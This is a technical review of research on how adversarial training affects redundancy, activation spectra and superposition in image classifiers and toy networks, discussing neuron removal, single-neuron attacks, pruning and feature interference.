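A subset of neurons can pass the DR test and still fail completely on some classes. Suppose a full-layer probe gets 90% accuracy on each of ten equally common classes. At δ = 0.9, a subset needs an average accuracy of 81% to pass. It could reach that by losing 9 points on every class, or by keeping nine classes at 90% and getting every image of the tenth wrong.

Nanda and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. For *K* classes with accuracies *a*₁ to *a*<sub>K</sub> and mean accuracy *ā*, it is

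$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}|a_i-a_j|}{2K^2\,\bar a}$$

The index is 0 if every class has the same accuracy. In the example, it stays at 0 if the accuracy loss is spread evenly across classes and rises to 0.10 if the loss is all in one class.

As Nanda and colleagues dropped neurons, accuracy fell and the Gini index rose on every dataset and for every model they compared. Part of the rise comes from the formula, which divides by the mean accuracy. Two classes at 95% and 85% have an index of 0.028, while two at 55% and 45% have an index of 0.05, although the gap is ten points in both cases. They therefore also plotted the accuracy of each class. With the whole layer, accuracy was nearly uniform across classes. As they dropped neurons, a few classes lost far more accuracy than the rest, and with the smallest subsets the probes gave almost the same answer for every image.

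These results don't show whether adversarial training makes the losses more or less even across classes. This matters because robust accuracy is often very uneven even before neurons are removed. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has clean accuracy ranging from 72.3% on the worst class to 94.4% on the best, while its robust accuracy ranges from 25.7% to 74.7%.

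Removing neurons without retraining a probe also lowers accuracy much more on some classes than on others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) silenced single neurons in ordinary networks trained on ImageNet and on Places. Overall accuracy barely moved, but accuracy on particular classes dropped sharply. Because the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, the worst-hit of its 1,000 classes will look bad partly by chance. The results from silencing several neurons at once are more convincing. Silencing the five most informative neurons for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28%, and silencing ten lowered it by more than 40%.

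### Attacks aimed at single neurons

A few years before anyone measured DR, researchers were already asking whether adversarial examples work by exploiting a few weak neurons. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, defined a neuron's sensitivity by the smallest change to its output that makes the network misclassify an image. For the penultimate layer there is an exact formula:

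$$\Delta(i,x)=\frac{l_y-l_{\hat y}}{W_{i,\hat y}-W_{i,y}}$$

Here *l<sub>y</sub>* is the score of the correct class *y*, *l<sub>ŷ</sub>* is the score of a wrong class *ŷ*, and *W<sub>i,y</sub>* is the weight from neuron *i* to class *y*. A small Δ means the neuron is sensitive. For example, suppose "pig" scores 5 and "airliner" scores 3. If a neuron has a weight of −0.1 to "pig" and 0.4 to "airliner", each unit of extra activation narrows the gap by 0.5, so closing it takes 4 units and Δ is 4.

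This calculation changes the neuron directly, but a real attacker can only change the image. Suri and Evans therefore searched for a small change to the image that would make the network give the same output as if that one neuron had shifted by Δ. They ran this attack separately on several of the most sensitive neurons and counted a success if any attempt worked. The results below are for ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 3 on ImageNet, where the networks are ResNet-50s, and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where they are VGG-19s with 512 neurons in the penultimate layer.

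| Network | Clean accuracy | Success of ordinary PGD | Success with one target neuron | Success with 16 tried in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1% | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2-robust | 57.9% | 58.3% | 30.4% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.0% | 97.8% | 33.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-robust | 86.7% | 34.8% | 9.4% | 31.8% |

On ImageNet, the one-neuron attack is 96% as successful as ordinary PGD against the standard model, but only 52% as successful against the robust one. This gap is more likely due to the size of the allowed perturbation than to the robust model depending less on any one neuron. An ℓ2 limit of 3 is far more than an attacker needs against a standard ImageNet model, so even an attack limited to one neuron almost always succeeds. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 34% for the standard model and 27% for the robust one, a difference too small to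 support the idea that the robust model depends less on single neurons.

The name of the attack is also a little misleading. The search is for an image that produces an output one neuron could have caused, but the altered image can also change hundreds of other neurons. So although the attack shows that a single neuron can serve as a good target for the search, it doesn't show that the network fails because of that neuron.

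Suri and Evans then tried to produce robustness by reducing sensitivity. They trained a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial examples, using a penalty to discourage heavy reliance on any one neuron. It kept 92.9% clean accuracy, and ℓ2 PGD succeeded against it 40.8% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the standard model. But attacks that they computed on a standard model and transferred to this one had high success rates, which is a common warning sign that a network has become hard for gradient-based attacks to search without becoming much more robust. The lower PGD success rate therefore may not show that spreading out a network's reliance on its neurons can itself make the network robust.

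Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, used the same term differently, to mean how much a neuron's output changes, on average, between an image and its adversarial version. By this measure, adversarial training makes neurons much less sensitive. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 changed the most sensitive neurons in the last convolutional layer by an average of 1.88 times their original activation in the standard model and 0.66 times in the robust one.

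We would expect robust training to make the last layer less sensitive to attack, since a network whose last layer changes a lot under attack will usually get the wrong answer. The reduced sensitivity is only weak evidence about how information is spread across neurons. In both networks, the top 10% of neurons were still clearly more sensitive than the others.

When Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the outputs of those top 10% in the standard VGG-16 by about 0.7, accuracy on clean images collapsed. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen other neurons did little harm. So the neurons that attacks disturb most are also ones the standard network needs for ordinary images. They didn't repeat this on the robust network, which would have tested whether its accuracy depends less on such a group.

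*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) similarly removed first-layer filters one at a time from ordinary ResNets, and called a filter fragile if removing it reduced accuracy more than average. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, small attacks disturbed fragile and other filters more equally after 100 epochs than after 10. So training without adversarial examples may also reduce some of the difference in how much attacks disturb each group.

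### Removal with the original output layer

No published study appears to have removed random neurons from matched standard and robust ImageNet networks while keeping the original output layer. The evidence that robust networks degrade more gradually comes only from experiments that removed random neurons and then trained a new probe. Several other experiments resemble the missing test, but their results don't clearly favour robust networks.

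Suri and Evans had hoped to make networks more robust by deleting their sensitive neurons, but deleting the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3. Deleting nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference. They saw the same pattern in standard and adversarially trained models, though they don't give separate figures.

The half that can be removed without harm probably includes many neurons that do very little. In the two robust CIFAR-10 networks, roughly the last 110 of the 512 neurons in the sensitivity ranking had almost the same activation for every image. Adversarial training also set more activations to zero than ordinary training did. These near-silent neurons help explain why deleting a well-chosen half does no harm, but they can't explain a high DR. If a fifth of a layer is silent, about a fifth of the neurons in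 a random tenth of it will be silent too, which leaves the probe with even fewer useful neurons.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared standard and robust ImageNet networks without retraining them, but removed only one channel at a time. In a convolutional layer, a channel is one filter's output across the whole image. They tested standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and robust versions trained at an ℓ2 ε of 3. The test images had the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They set each channel to zero in turn and counted separately how many correct shape-based answers and correct texture-based answers changed.

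Removing one spiral-detecting channel from the standard AlexNet changed 18 shape-based answers and 22 texture-based ones. No network had more than 877 correct answers before removal, so a single channel can influence a noticeable share of decisions on these deliberately confusing images. Removing texture-detecting channels from the standard AlexNet changed nearly twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, the two counts were about equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust neurons are generalists that detect simple features, and suggest that this might help with transfer. Their scores identify which decisions a channel contributes to, but they don't measure how many channels a network can lose before its accuracy drops.

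The most striking result for a frozen output layer comes from a control experiment by Kulkarni and Weng, who mainly study a test-time defence. The defence passes each image through an adversarially trained network twice. The first pass uses every neuron to predict a class. The second keeps only the penultimate-layer neurons that matter most for that class, sets the others close to zero, and gives the final prediction.

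One experiment ranked 2,048 neurons in an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 by how much each class's score fell when a neuron was silenced, then kept 750 of them. Clean accuracy stayed at 64.10%, and robust accuracy rose from 34.62% to 35.48% under the strongest set of attacks tested. The unchanged clean accuracy is weak evidence of redundancy, because the network's first prediction determines which neurons are kept. If the first pass predicts "pig", the second pass keeps the neurons that most support "pig", so it will usually predict "pig" again.

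In the control, Kulkarni and Weng gave each class a random set of neurons instead, keeping 50 of the 640 penultimate neurons in a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 85.36% to 85.23%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.17% to 56.14%. Because the sets were random, the choice of set should give the output layer very little information about the class. A robust network therefore appears able to lose 92% of its penultimate neurons, without retraining, and keep nearly all of its clean and robust accuracy.

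This result is encouraging but not a clean test. Kulkarni and Weng still used a full first pass to choose which neurons to keep, and they didn't try one fixed random subset for all images. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, so the remaining neurons have far fewer classes to separate than on ImageNet. Most importantly, they didn't test a standard network, which might have done just as well. The robustness to removal also seems limited to the deepest layers. When they kept 50 chosen neurons in an earlier layer of a ResNet-18, clean accuracy dropped a lot.

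Kulkarni and Weng also looked at which neurons change during an attack, in five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. When an attack succeeded, the important neurons for the correct class lost 33% of their activation on average, and those for the wrongly predicted class gained 33%. Neurons that weren't important for any class changed by less than 1%. Some of this is expected, since an attack can hardly succeed without lowering one class's score and raising another's. The results still suggest that attacks on robust networks act mainly through particular groups of neurons, even if information about each class is widely spread.

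### Pruning and retraining

Pruning studies, which remove parts of a network to make it smaller, also provide evidence on whether robust accuracy survives removal, but most of them test something different from DR. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 methods for producing small robust networks. Nearly all of them train or fine-tune the network around the pruning step, and many remove individual weights, which can leave every neuron in place with fewer connections.

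*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts from an adversarially trained network and gives each weight an importance score. It adjusts the scores, with the weights held fixed, to minimize the loss on adversarial examples. It then deletes the lowest-scoring weights and continues adversarial training on the rest. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, after two kinds of adversarial training.

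| Weights removed | Newer method, clean | Newer method, robust | Method of Mądry and colleagues, clean | Method of Mądry and colleagues, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.9% | 79.4% | 44.2% |
| 90% | 80.5% | 49.5% | 76.6% | 45.1% |
| 95% | 78.9% | 48.7% | 74.0% | 44.7% |
| 99% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 59.9% | 37.9% |

When most of a network's weights are removed, the training method affects whether clean or robust accuracy falls more. After the newer method, a network with 1% of its weights keeps 89% of its clean accuracy and 80% of its robust accuracy. After the method of Mądry and colleagues, it keeps 75% of its clean accuracy and 86% of its robust accuracy. With either method, 10% of the weights are enough for nearly the original clean and robust accuracy.

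A robust network can be highly compressible, but how much accuracy it keeps depends heavily on which weights are removed. Engineers usually remove the smallest weights, which works well for standard networks. When Sehwag and colleagues removed 99% of the weights this way from the network trained with the newer method, it had 63.2% clean and 34.1% robust accuracy even after fine-tuning, 10 and 7.6 points lower than when they used their importance scores to choose the weights.

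Retraining can't always repair the damage either. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) grouped the neurons of several networks by the size of their weights, removed one group at a time, and retrained the whole network. Removing the top 10% of neurons from ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 cut their CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 10%, which is chance, and 20 more epochs of training didn't restore it. The networks recovered from the loss of any other group, and sometimes did better than before. Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights.

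This is consistent with the DR results, which cover only random neurons in the penultimate layer. But it means that success with random subsets doesn't reliably predict what happens when the missing neurons aren't random or come from across the network.

Pruning can even make a network more robust. Sehwag and colleagues took non-robust networks, used a robust training objective to learn which weights to delete, and left the rest unchanged. Some of the subnetworks were highly robust. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so the accuracy of a carefully pruned network depends on that choice as well as on how the original network spread its information.

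## Why a random subset of neurons can stand in for the whole layer

Random subsets probably work because the neurons in a layer don't vary independently. If a fairly small number of signals drive most of the activity in 2,048 neurons, and each signal affects many of them, almost any large enough sample of neurons contains all the signals. This explanation fits most of what Nanda and colleagues found, with one exception. It also suggests two ways adversarial training could raise DR.

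### Fifty signals in 2,048 neurons

Suppose a layer encodes 50 independent signals of equal strength, and every neuron outputs a weighted sum of all 50, with its own random weights. Each neuron then gives one linear equation in 50 unknowns, so without noise any 50 neurons are enough to recover the signals.

Noise increases the number of neurons needed. Suppose each neuron adds independent noise with a tenth of the variance that the signals produce. The best linear readout of 205 random neurons then recovers about 97% of each signal's variance, compared with 99.8% for the whole layer. If the noise has as much variance as the signals produce, the figures are 77% and 98%.

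Suppose that 50 of a layer's 2,048 neurons each carry a different signal and the rest do nothing. A random 10% of the neurons keeps only about five of the signals.

In an intermediate case, about 41 neurons copy each signal. Real networks may do something like this. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) cites earlier work by Doimo and colleagues, which found that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons. Without noise, the three layers compare as follows.

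| How the layer stores 50 signals | Signals recovered from 205 random neurons | Signals recovered from 102 random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron mixes all the signals | 50 | 50 |
| Each signal has about 41 copies | 49 | 44 |
| Each signal has one neuron | 5 | 2.5 |

Copying works almost as well as mixing for a random 10% of the layer, but starts to lose signals at 5%.

Researchers usually describe such layers in terms of directions. A direction is a set of weights, one for each neuron. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The variances along these directions make up the layer's spectrum. Bi and colleagues convert the spectrum into an effective number of directions:

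$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is direction *i*'s share of the total variance. If 50 directions have equal shares and the rest have none, *r*<sub>eff</sub> is 50. Bi and colleagues define spectral redundancy as 1 minus *r*<sub>eff</sub> divided by the number of neurons. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, this example gives 1 − 50/2,048, or about 0.98.

All three layers in the table have almost exactly this spectrum, although random subsets of their neurons behave very differently. A spectrum measures how many directions a layer uses, but not how many neurons each direction involves.

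### Principal components and random projections

Nanda and colleagues compared probes trained on *k* random neurons with probes trained on the top *k* principal components. The principal components did better when *k* was below about 20% of the layer. Above that, the two were close. The bottom *k* components, which have the least variance, did much worse than random neurons.

This is roughly what the low-dimensional account predicts. The top components capture the strongest signals first, while a random subset mixes all the signals, so a probe needs more neurons to separate them. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a large enough random subset captures about as much variance as *k* dimensions can. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because once 20% of the neurons give nearly full probe accuracy, any two decent ways of reducing the layer will have similar accuracy.

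Text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, behave similarly. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) halved the size of embeddings from six text encoders, either by removing dimensions at random or by using PCA. Random removal kept 95% to 98% of the original classification performance, and PCA kept 98% to 100%. On search tasks, random removal kept 87% to almost 100% and beat PCA for two encoders.

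Random projection, which replaces the layer with *k* random weighted sums of all its neurons, is an exception. It would work much better than dropping neurons in the layer with one neuron per signal, since 205 random sums recover all 50 signals, but it would make little difference in the mixed layer. Random projections should therefore do at least about as well as random subsets, but Nanda and colleagues found that they did significantly worse in both the standard and the robust ResNet-50.

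One possible reason is that some neurons are much noisier than others. Suppose half the neurons in a layer copy a two-class label, as +1 or −1, and the other half produce only noise with a standard deviation of 10. Ten random neurons almost always include a clean copy, and the probe can give the rest zero weight. Ten random sums of all the neurons each contain noise from the whole layer, and the best linear readout of them is right only 62% of the time. Nanda and colleagues favour an explanation of this general kind, in which learned neurons are better axes than random directions.

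Another possibility is that the probes on the projections didn't train as well, since every probe had the same training settings. Projecting the layer onto 2,048 random sums loses no information, but a random matrix of that size typically stretches some directions thousands of times more than others, and gradient descent learns slowly along the shrunken ones. If random projections still do worse at the full 2,048 dimensions, training must be at least part of the problem. Solving for the best probe exactly would be a better check.

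Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) studied models trained to match images with captions. Removing random directions from their embeddings usually lowered accuracy on ImageNet, but removing the same number of directions that the study had identified as noise did not. However, *To MRL or not to MRL* (2026) reports that Inkiriwang and colleagues compared several ways of shrinking text embeddings in 2025 and found random projections the most consistently effective.

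### Layer width and Matryoshka training

If redundancy comes from having more neurons than signals, it should disappear in a narrow enough layer. Nanda and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50s whose penultimate layers had fewer than 2,048 neurons from the start of training. Redundancy declined as the layer got narrower. With eight neurons, a probe needed more than 90% of the layer, which means all eight, to come close to full accuracy. This is good evidence that width matters, though it doesn't show how many directions the 2,048-neuron layer uses.

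Matryoshka representation learning provides a stricter test of whether information spreads across neurons by default. It trains a network so that the first 8 neurons of a layer can classify images on their own, as can the first 16, the first 32 and so on. This encourages the network to put the most important information in the first neurons. Even so, Nanda and colleagues found that random neurons from anywhere in a Matryoshka ResNet-50 supported accurate probes. The first neurons had an advantage only when the probe used very few neurons. As the number of neurons increased, random subsets from ordinary networks soon performed as well.

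Measured by CKA, however, random parts of the Matryoshka layer resembled the whole layer much less than random parts of the standard and robust layers did. This is probably because Matryoshka training gives the front neurons more variance, as Takeshita and colleagues (2026) observed in text encoders. A random 10% of the layer misses most of the first eight neurons, which lowers CKA a lot if those neurons vary strongly, but the probe can still find the same information in other neurons.

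In the 2026 study, Takeshita and colleagues also trained five pairs of text encoders that differed only in whether they used Matryoshka training. When they cut the last dimensions off the embeddings, the ordinary encoders did better almost every time until they had cut about 80%. Beyond that, the Matryoshka encoders had a growing advantage. So explicit training for truncation seems to help mainly when very little of the embedding remains, in both text and images.

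### Dropout and correlations between neurons

Nanda and colleagues expected DR to rise in networks trained with dropout or with DeCov, a penalty on covariance between neurons. Both are meant to stop neurons from relying on one another. They trained eight ResNet-50s with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and one with DeCov, and found almost no effect on DR.

The dropout result is less surprising given that, in the digit networks Gutknecht and colleagues studied, dropout greatly reduced the dependence on single neurons but raised redundancy only moderately. A retrained probe can work even if the original network could not cope with missing neurons.

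The low-dimensional account predicts that DR would fall if DeCov made all 2,048 neurons uncorrelated, because they would then use 2,048 directions. Nanda and colleagues expected the opposite. They don't report how far the penalty reduced the correlations, so it may have been too weak to matter. Pairwise correlations are also a poor guide to redundancy. In the layer that mixes 50 signals, the correlation between two neurons averages about 0.11 in absolute value, yet any 50 neurons determine all the others.

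Takeshita and colleagues objected in a 2025 study that correlated dimensions don't explain why truncating embeddings does so little harm. They saved versions of two text encoders during training and found that correlations between dimensions fell, while half-size embeddings kept the same share of full performance. But in one of the encoders, T5, the average correlation stayed close to 0.09 throughout and the half-size embeddings kept roughly 98% to 102% of full performance. With so little variation in either quantity, the experiment could hardly have found a relationship in T5, which weakens the objection.

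An alternative explanation is that many dimensions are harmful, so random removal gets rid of bad dimensions as well as good ones. Removing one dimension at a time from the encoder E5-large raised its average classification score for 430 of the 1,024 dimensions. But the scores all fell between about 0.7140 and 0.7146, and removing single dimensions from a redundant embedding would also be expected to cause small changes in both directions.

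Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, compared encoders and found that those with more redundant embeddings lost less from truncation, which is closer to the low-dimensional account. Two of the encoders kept nearly all their classification performance with eight dimensions, about 0.2% of the original number.

### Activation spectra after adversarial training

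Adversarial training could raise DR by leaving fewer directions in use. Kong, Margalit and colleagues tested this in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) by passing 2,816 ImageNet images through standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. The robust ResNet-50 was trained with an ℓ2 ε of 3, as in the DR experiments. At each layer they fitted a power law, in which the variance of the *n*th principal component is proportional to *n*<sup>−α</sup>. A larger α means variance falls off faster, so fewer directions account for most of it.

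Across the layers tested, α was slightly larger in the robust networks, but it was well below 1 in both kinds of network. A slight change in α has a modest effect on the number of components needed to capture most of the variance. If the variances of 2,048 components followed a power law exactly, capturing 90% of the total would take 1,665 components at α = 0.5, 1,488 at α = 0.7 and 902 at α = 1.

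The interest in α comes from neuroscience. Stringer and colleagues found an α of about 1 in the visual cortex of mice. They also proved that, with very many neurons, a response that varies smoothly with a *d*-dimensional input must have a spectrum that falls faster than *n*<sup>−(1+2/*d*)</sup>. If the spectrum falls too slowly, a tiny change in the image can change the response a lot, as happens with adversarial examples. Kong and colleagues add that the later components tend to reflect finer detail. They found that fewer neurons in the robust networks preferred very fine patterns, as one might expect if adversarial training removes non-robust features.

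This evidence has limits. Across 40 networks, the correlation between α and robust accuracy was only 0.36. It fell to 0.16, which is not statistically significant, when Kong and colleagues used a different regression method to choose the layer to measure in each network. They chose the layer that best predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex, usually an early or middle one, while DR concerns the penultimate layer. Depth matters here, since *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) found that variance fell off slowly in the intermediate layers of an ImageNet autoencoder and quickly in its final layers.

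A language model provides a better-controlled comparison. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained seven versions of GPT-2 Small from the same checkpoint, on the same text in the same order. One had ordinary training and six had adversarial training of varying strength, with attacks on the numerical representations of words. The spectrum of the model's activations fell off faster as the adversarial training got stronger. A difference in training recipe can't explain this, as it might for the two ResNet-50s that Nanda and colleagues compared. It remains to be seen whether image classifiers trained from scratch follow the same trend. (*Complexity Matters* (2024) also reports that adversarial training lowers a network's effective dimensionality, though not by a measure based on the activation spectrum.)

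Robust networks don't always use fewer directions, however. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, trained networks on handwritten digits with a penalty that pushed the spectrum towards α = 1. A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons became much more robust without seeing any adversarial examples, yet its effective dimension was much higher than that of an ordinary network. The ordinary spectrum fell off too fast, so moving it towards α = 1 added directions. *Parseval Networks* (2017) introduced another method for improving robustness and also found that its networks used more directions than the alternatives. In one layer, 99% of the variance took 81% of the available dimensions, against 0.4% in one of the comparison networks. So even if adversarial training does reduce the number of directions, other ways of making networks robust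 need not.

### Fewer directions or a more even spread

Adversarial training could also raise DR by spreading the same directions more evenly over the neurons. Nanda and colleagues' CKA scores help show how the two explanations relate.

Besides comparing images, one can compute linear CKA from the covariances *C<sub>ij</sub>* between neurons. The numerator adds up *C<sub>ij</sub>*² over every pair with one neuron in the subset and the other anywhere in the layer. The denominator is the square root of the same sum within the subset, multiplied by the square root of the sum over the whole layer. A random 10% of the neurons includes 10% of the pairs in the numerator. Within the subset, it includes 10% of the terms that pair a neuron with itself, but only about 1% of the others. For *k* random neurons out of *N*, this gives

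$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\frac{D\,u}{k}}}\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\qquad u=\frac{N\sum_i C_{ii}^2}{\left(\sum_i C_{ii}\right)^2}$$

The λ's are the variances along the principal components. The participation ratio, *D*, is another measure of the effective number of directions, and it equals 50 if the variance is split equally among 50 directions. The factor *u* measures how unevenly variance is divided among the neurons. It is 1 if every neuron has the same variance and grows as the variance concentrates in fewer neurons.

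In the layer with one neuron per signal, *D* is 50 and *u* is about 41, so the CKA between 205 random neurons and the whole layer is only 0.32. In the mixed and copied layers, *u* is close to 1 and CKA is about 0.9. The robust ResNet-50 scored just above 0.9 with the same number of neurons, so by this measure it looks much like a layer with about 50 evenly spread signals.

The same reasoning implies that the CKA between two random subsets is roughly the square of the CKA between one of them and the whole layer. For the robust network this gives about 0.81, and Nanda and colleagues measured about 0.8. Their standard network reached a similar score with 20% of its neurons, compared with 10% for the robust network. These scores imply that the product *Du* is about 57 for the robust network and 128 for the standard one. The values are rough because the scores are rounded, but since *u* is at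 least 1, they are also upper limits on *D*. Both networks therefore concentrate most of their variance in a small number of directions, so this concentration doesn't require adversarial training.

The CKA gap shows that *Du* is less than half as large in the robust network, but not which factor is smaller. The spectra of Kong and colleagues and of Elimadi suggest that it is *D*, as do the silent neurons that Suri and Evans found in robust CIFAR-10 networks, since these would make *u* larger. If a fifth of a layer is silent and the other neurons have equal variance, *u* is 1.25. But a slight change in α is weak evidence for a twofold change in *D*, because *D* depends mostly on the first few components and Kong and colleagues fitted α mainly to components 10 to 999. No published study appears to report both *D* and *u* for the penultimate layers of matched standard and robust networks, although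 both are easy to compute from the public weights.

CKA mostly reflects the strongest directions, so the DR gap in probe accuracy needs a separate test. Random projections could provide one because they spread every direction evenly, which makes *u* close to 1 whatever the original layer looked like. If a robust network still needs fewer random projections than a standard one, a more even spread can't fully explain the gap. Nanda and colleagues ran projections on both networks but compared them only with random subsets. Before comparing the two networks' projections with each other, they would need to rule out the problem with probe training.

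Adversarial training could also change which directions have high variance, without changing how many there are or how evenly they spread. A probe needs fewer neurons if the information for its task lies in those directions. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) offers a hint of this in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In its visualisations, the directions it scored as robust look similar to the highest-variance directions, while the lowest-variance directions look like noise.

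*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) shows how to separate the two effects. It used standard and robust ResNet-50s to predict recordings from monkey visual cortex, and calculated the prediction error when one network's spectrum was combined with the other's directions. For area V1, the robust network's directions gave lower error throughout the network, while the choice of spectrum mattered only in the later layers. Repeating this swap with a transfer dataset's labels in place of the brain recordings would show whether a robust penultimate layer has fewer strong directions or more useful ones.

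## Whether adversarial training reduces the number of features a layer encodes

A layer can encode more features than it has high-variance directions. A layer of 20 neurons has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can encode 100 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. A robust layer that uses fewer directions than a standard one could therefore encode fewer features, or the same number with more overlap. Researchers have studied this mainly because superposition may make networks vulnerable to attack, in which case adversarial training should reduce it, but the evidence so far conflicts.

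### Superposition and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a very small network. Its input is a list *x* of feature values, most of them zero at any one time. The network squeezes the list into a smaller hidden layer *h* and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx\qquad\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of learned offsets, called biases. Column *i* of *W*, written *w<sub>i</sub>*, is the direction of feature *i* in the hidden layer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a version with 100 features and 20 hidden units, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. Before the bias and ReLU, the network's estimate of feature *i* is

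$$w_i^{\top}h=\|w_i\|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i^{\top}w_j)\,x_j$$

The sum on the right is interference, the part of the estimate that comes from other features. If all 100 directions have length 1, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap between two of them is at least 0.2.

Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs if the features are sparse, because only a few terms of the sum are then above zero, and a negative bias followed by ReLU removes small errors. But an attacker can change every term at once. Suppose each overlap is +0.2 or −0.2, and the attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the estimate. Each change adds only 0.002, but together they add about 0.2. The whole attack has an ℓ2 size of just under 0.1, and a change of the same size to feature *i* alone would move the estimate only about half as far. The arithmetic is the same as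 in the attack on a linear classifier, with overlaps in place of weights.

If the directions are evenly spread, the best attack of a given size moves the estimate by that size times the square root of the number of features per dimension, here √5. The squared error it causes therefore grows in proportion to features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked features per dimension, which they measured as the sum of all squared weights in *W* divided by the number of hidden units. (This works because an encoded feature's direction usually has a length of about 1.)

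*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism in classifiers. In a toy classifier with fewer hidden units than classes, the attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the attacks predicted from the overlaps. When the hidden layer had as many units as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

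Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. With two neurons in that layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted which other classes' scores an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They leave the question of how adversarial training affects the arrangement of features to future work.

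### Adversarial training in toy models

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks, ranging from one whose features were active on every input to one whose features were active on a tenth of them. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability to attack. Gorton and Lewis then trained a second set on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, with attacks up to 10% of the input's size. At a given sparsity, these robust networks had fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. In a pair they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

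Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried the same thing. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in their networks, but eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input.

Even in these small networks, vulnerability depends on more than the number of features. It dipped when features formed opposite pairs, where each feature overlaps only with its opposite. Because that overlap is negative, ReLU can remove the interference. Robust networks were also often less vulnerable than standard ones with the same number of features per dimension, so adversarial training probably changes how features are arranged as well as how many there are.

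Features per dimension is also an imperfect count. A network that shortened every direction by 10% would score 19% lower without losing a single feature, and shorter directions are one plausible response to attacks. (The formula that Gorton and Lewis print divides by the number of features, 100, instead of the 20 hidden units. This looks like a slip in notation, since the result could then hardly exceed 1.)

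In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) dealt with this by counting features one at a time, treating a feature as dropped if its vector was shorter than 0.01. In the same 100-feature model, robust networks dropped more features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90. This is better evidence that features really disappear, but Elimadi chose that range because robust networks consistently dropped more features there. At sparsities of 0.98 and above, both kinds of network encoded every feature.

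Elimadi then used a second dataset to test which features adversarial training removes. In it, 30 features had their values multiplied by 6.0 to serve as the robust ones, and the other 70 had theirs multiplied by 0.2 to serve as the non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while the standard network dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

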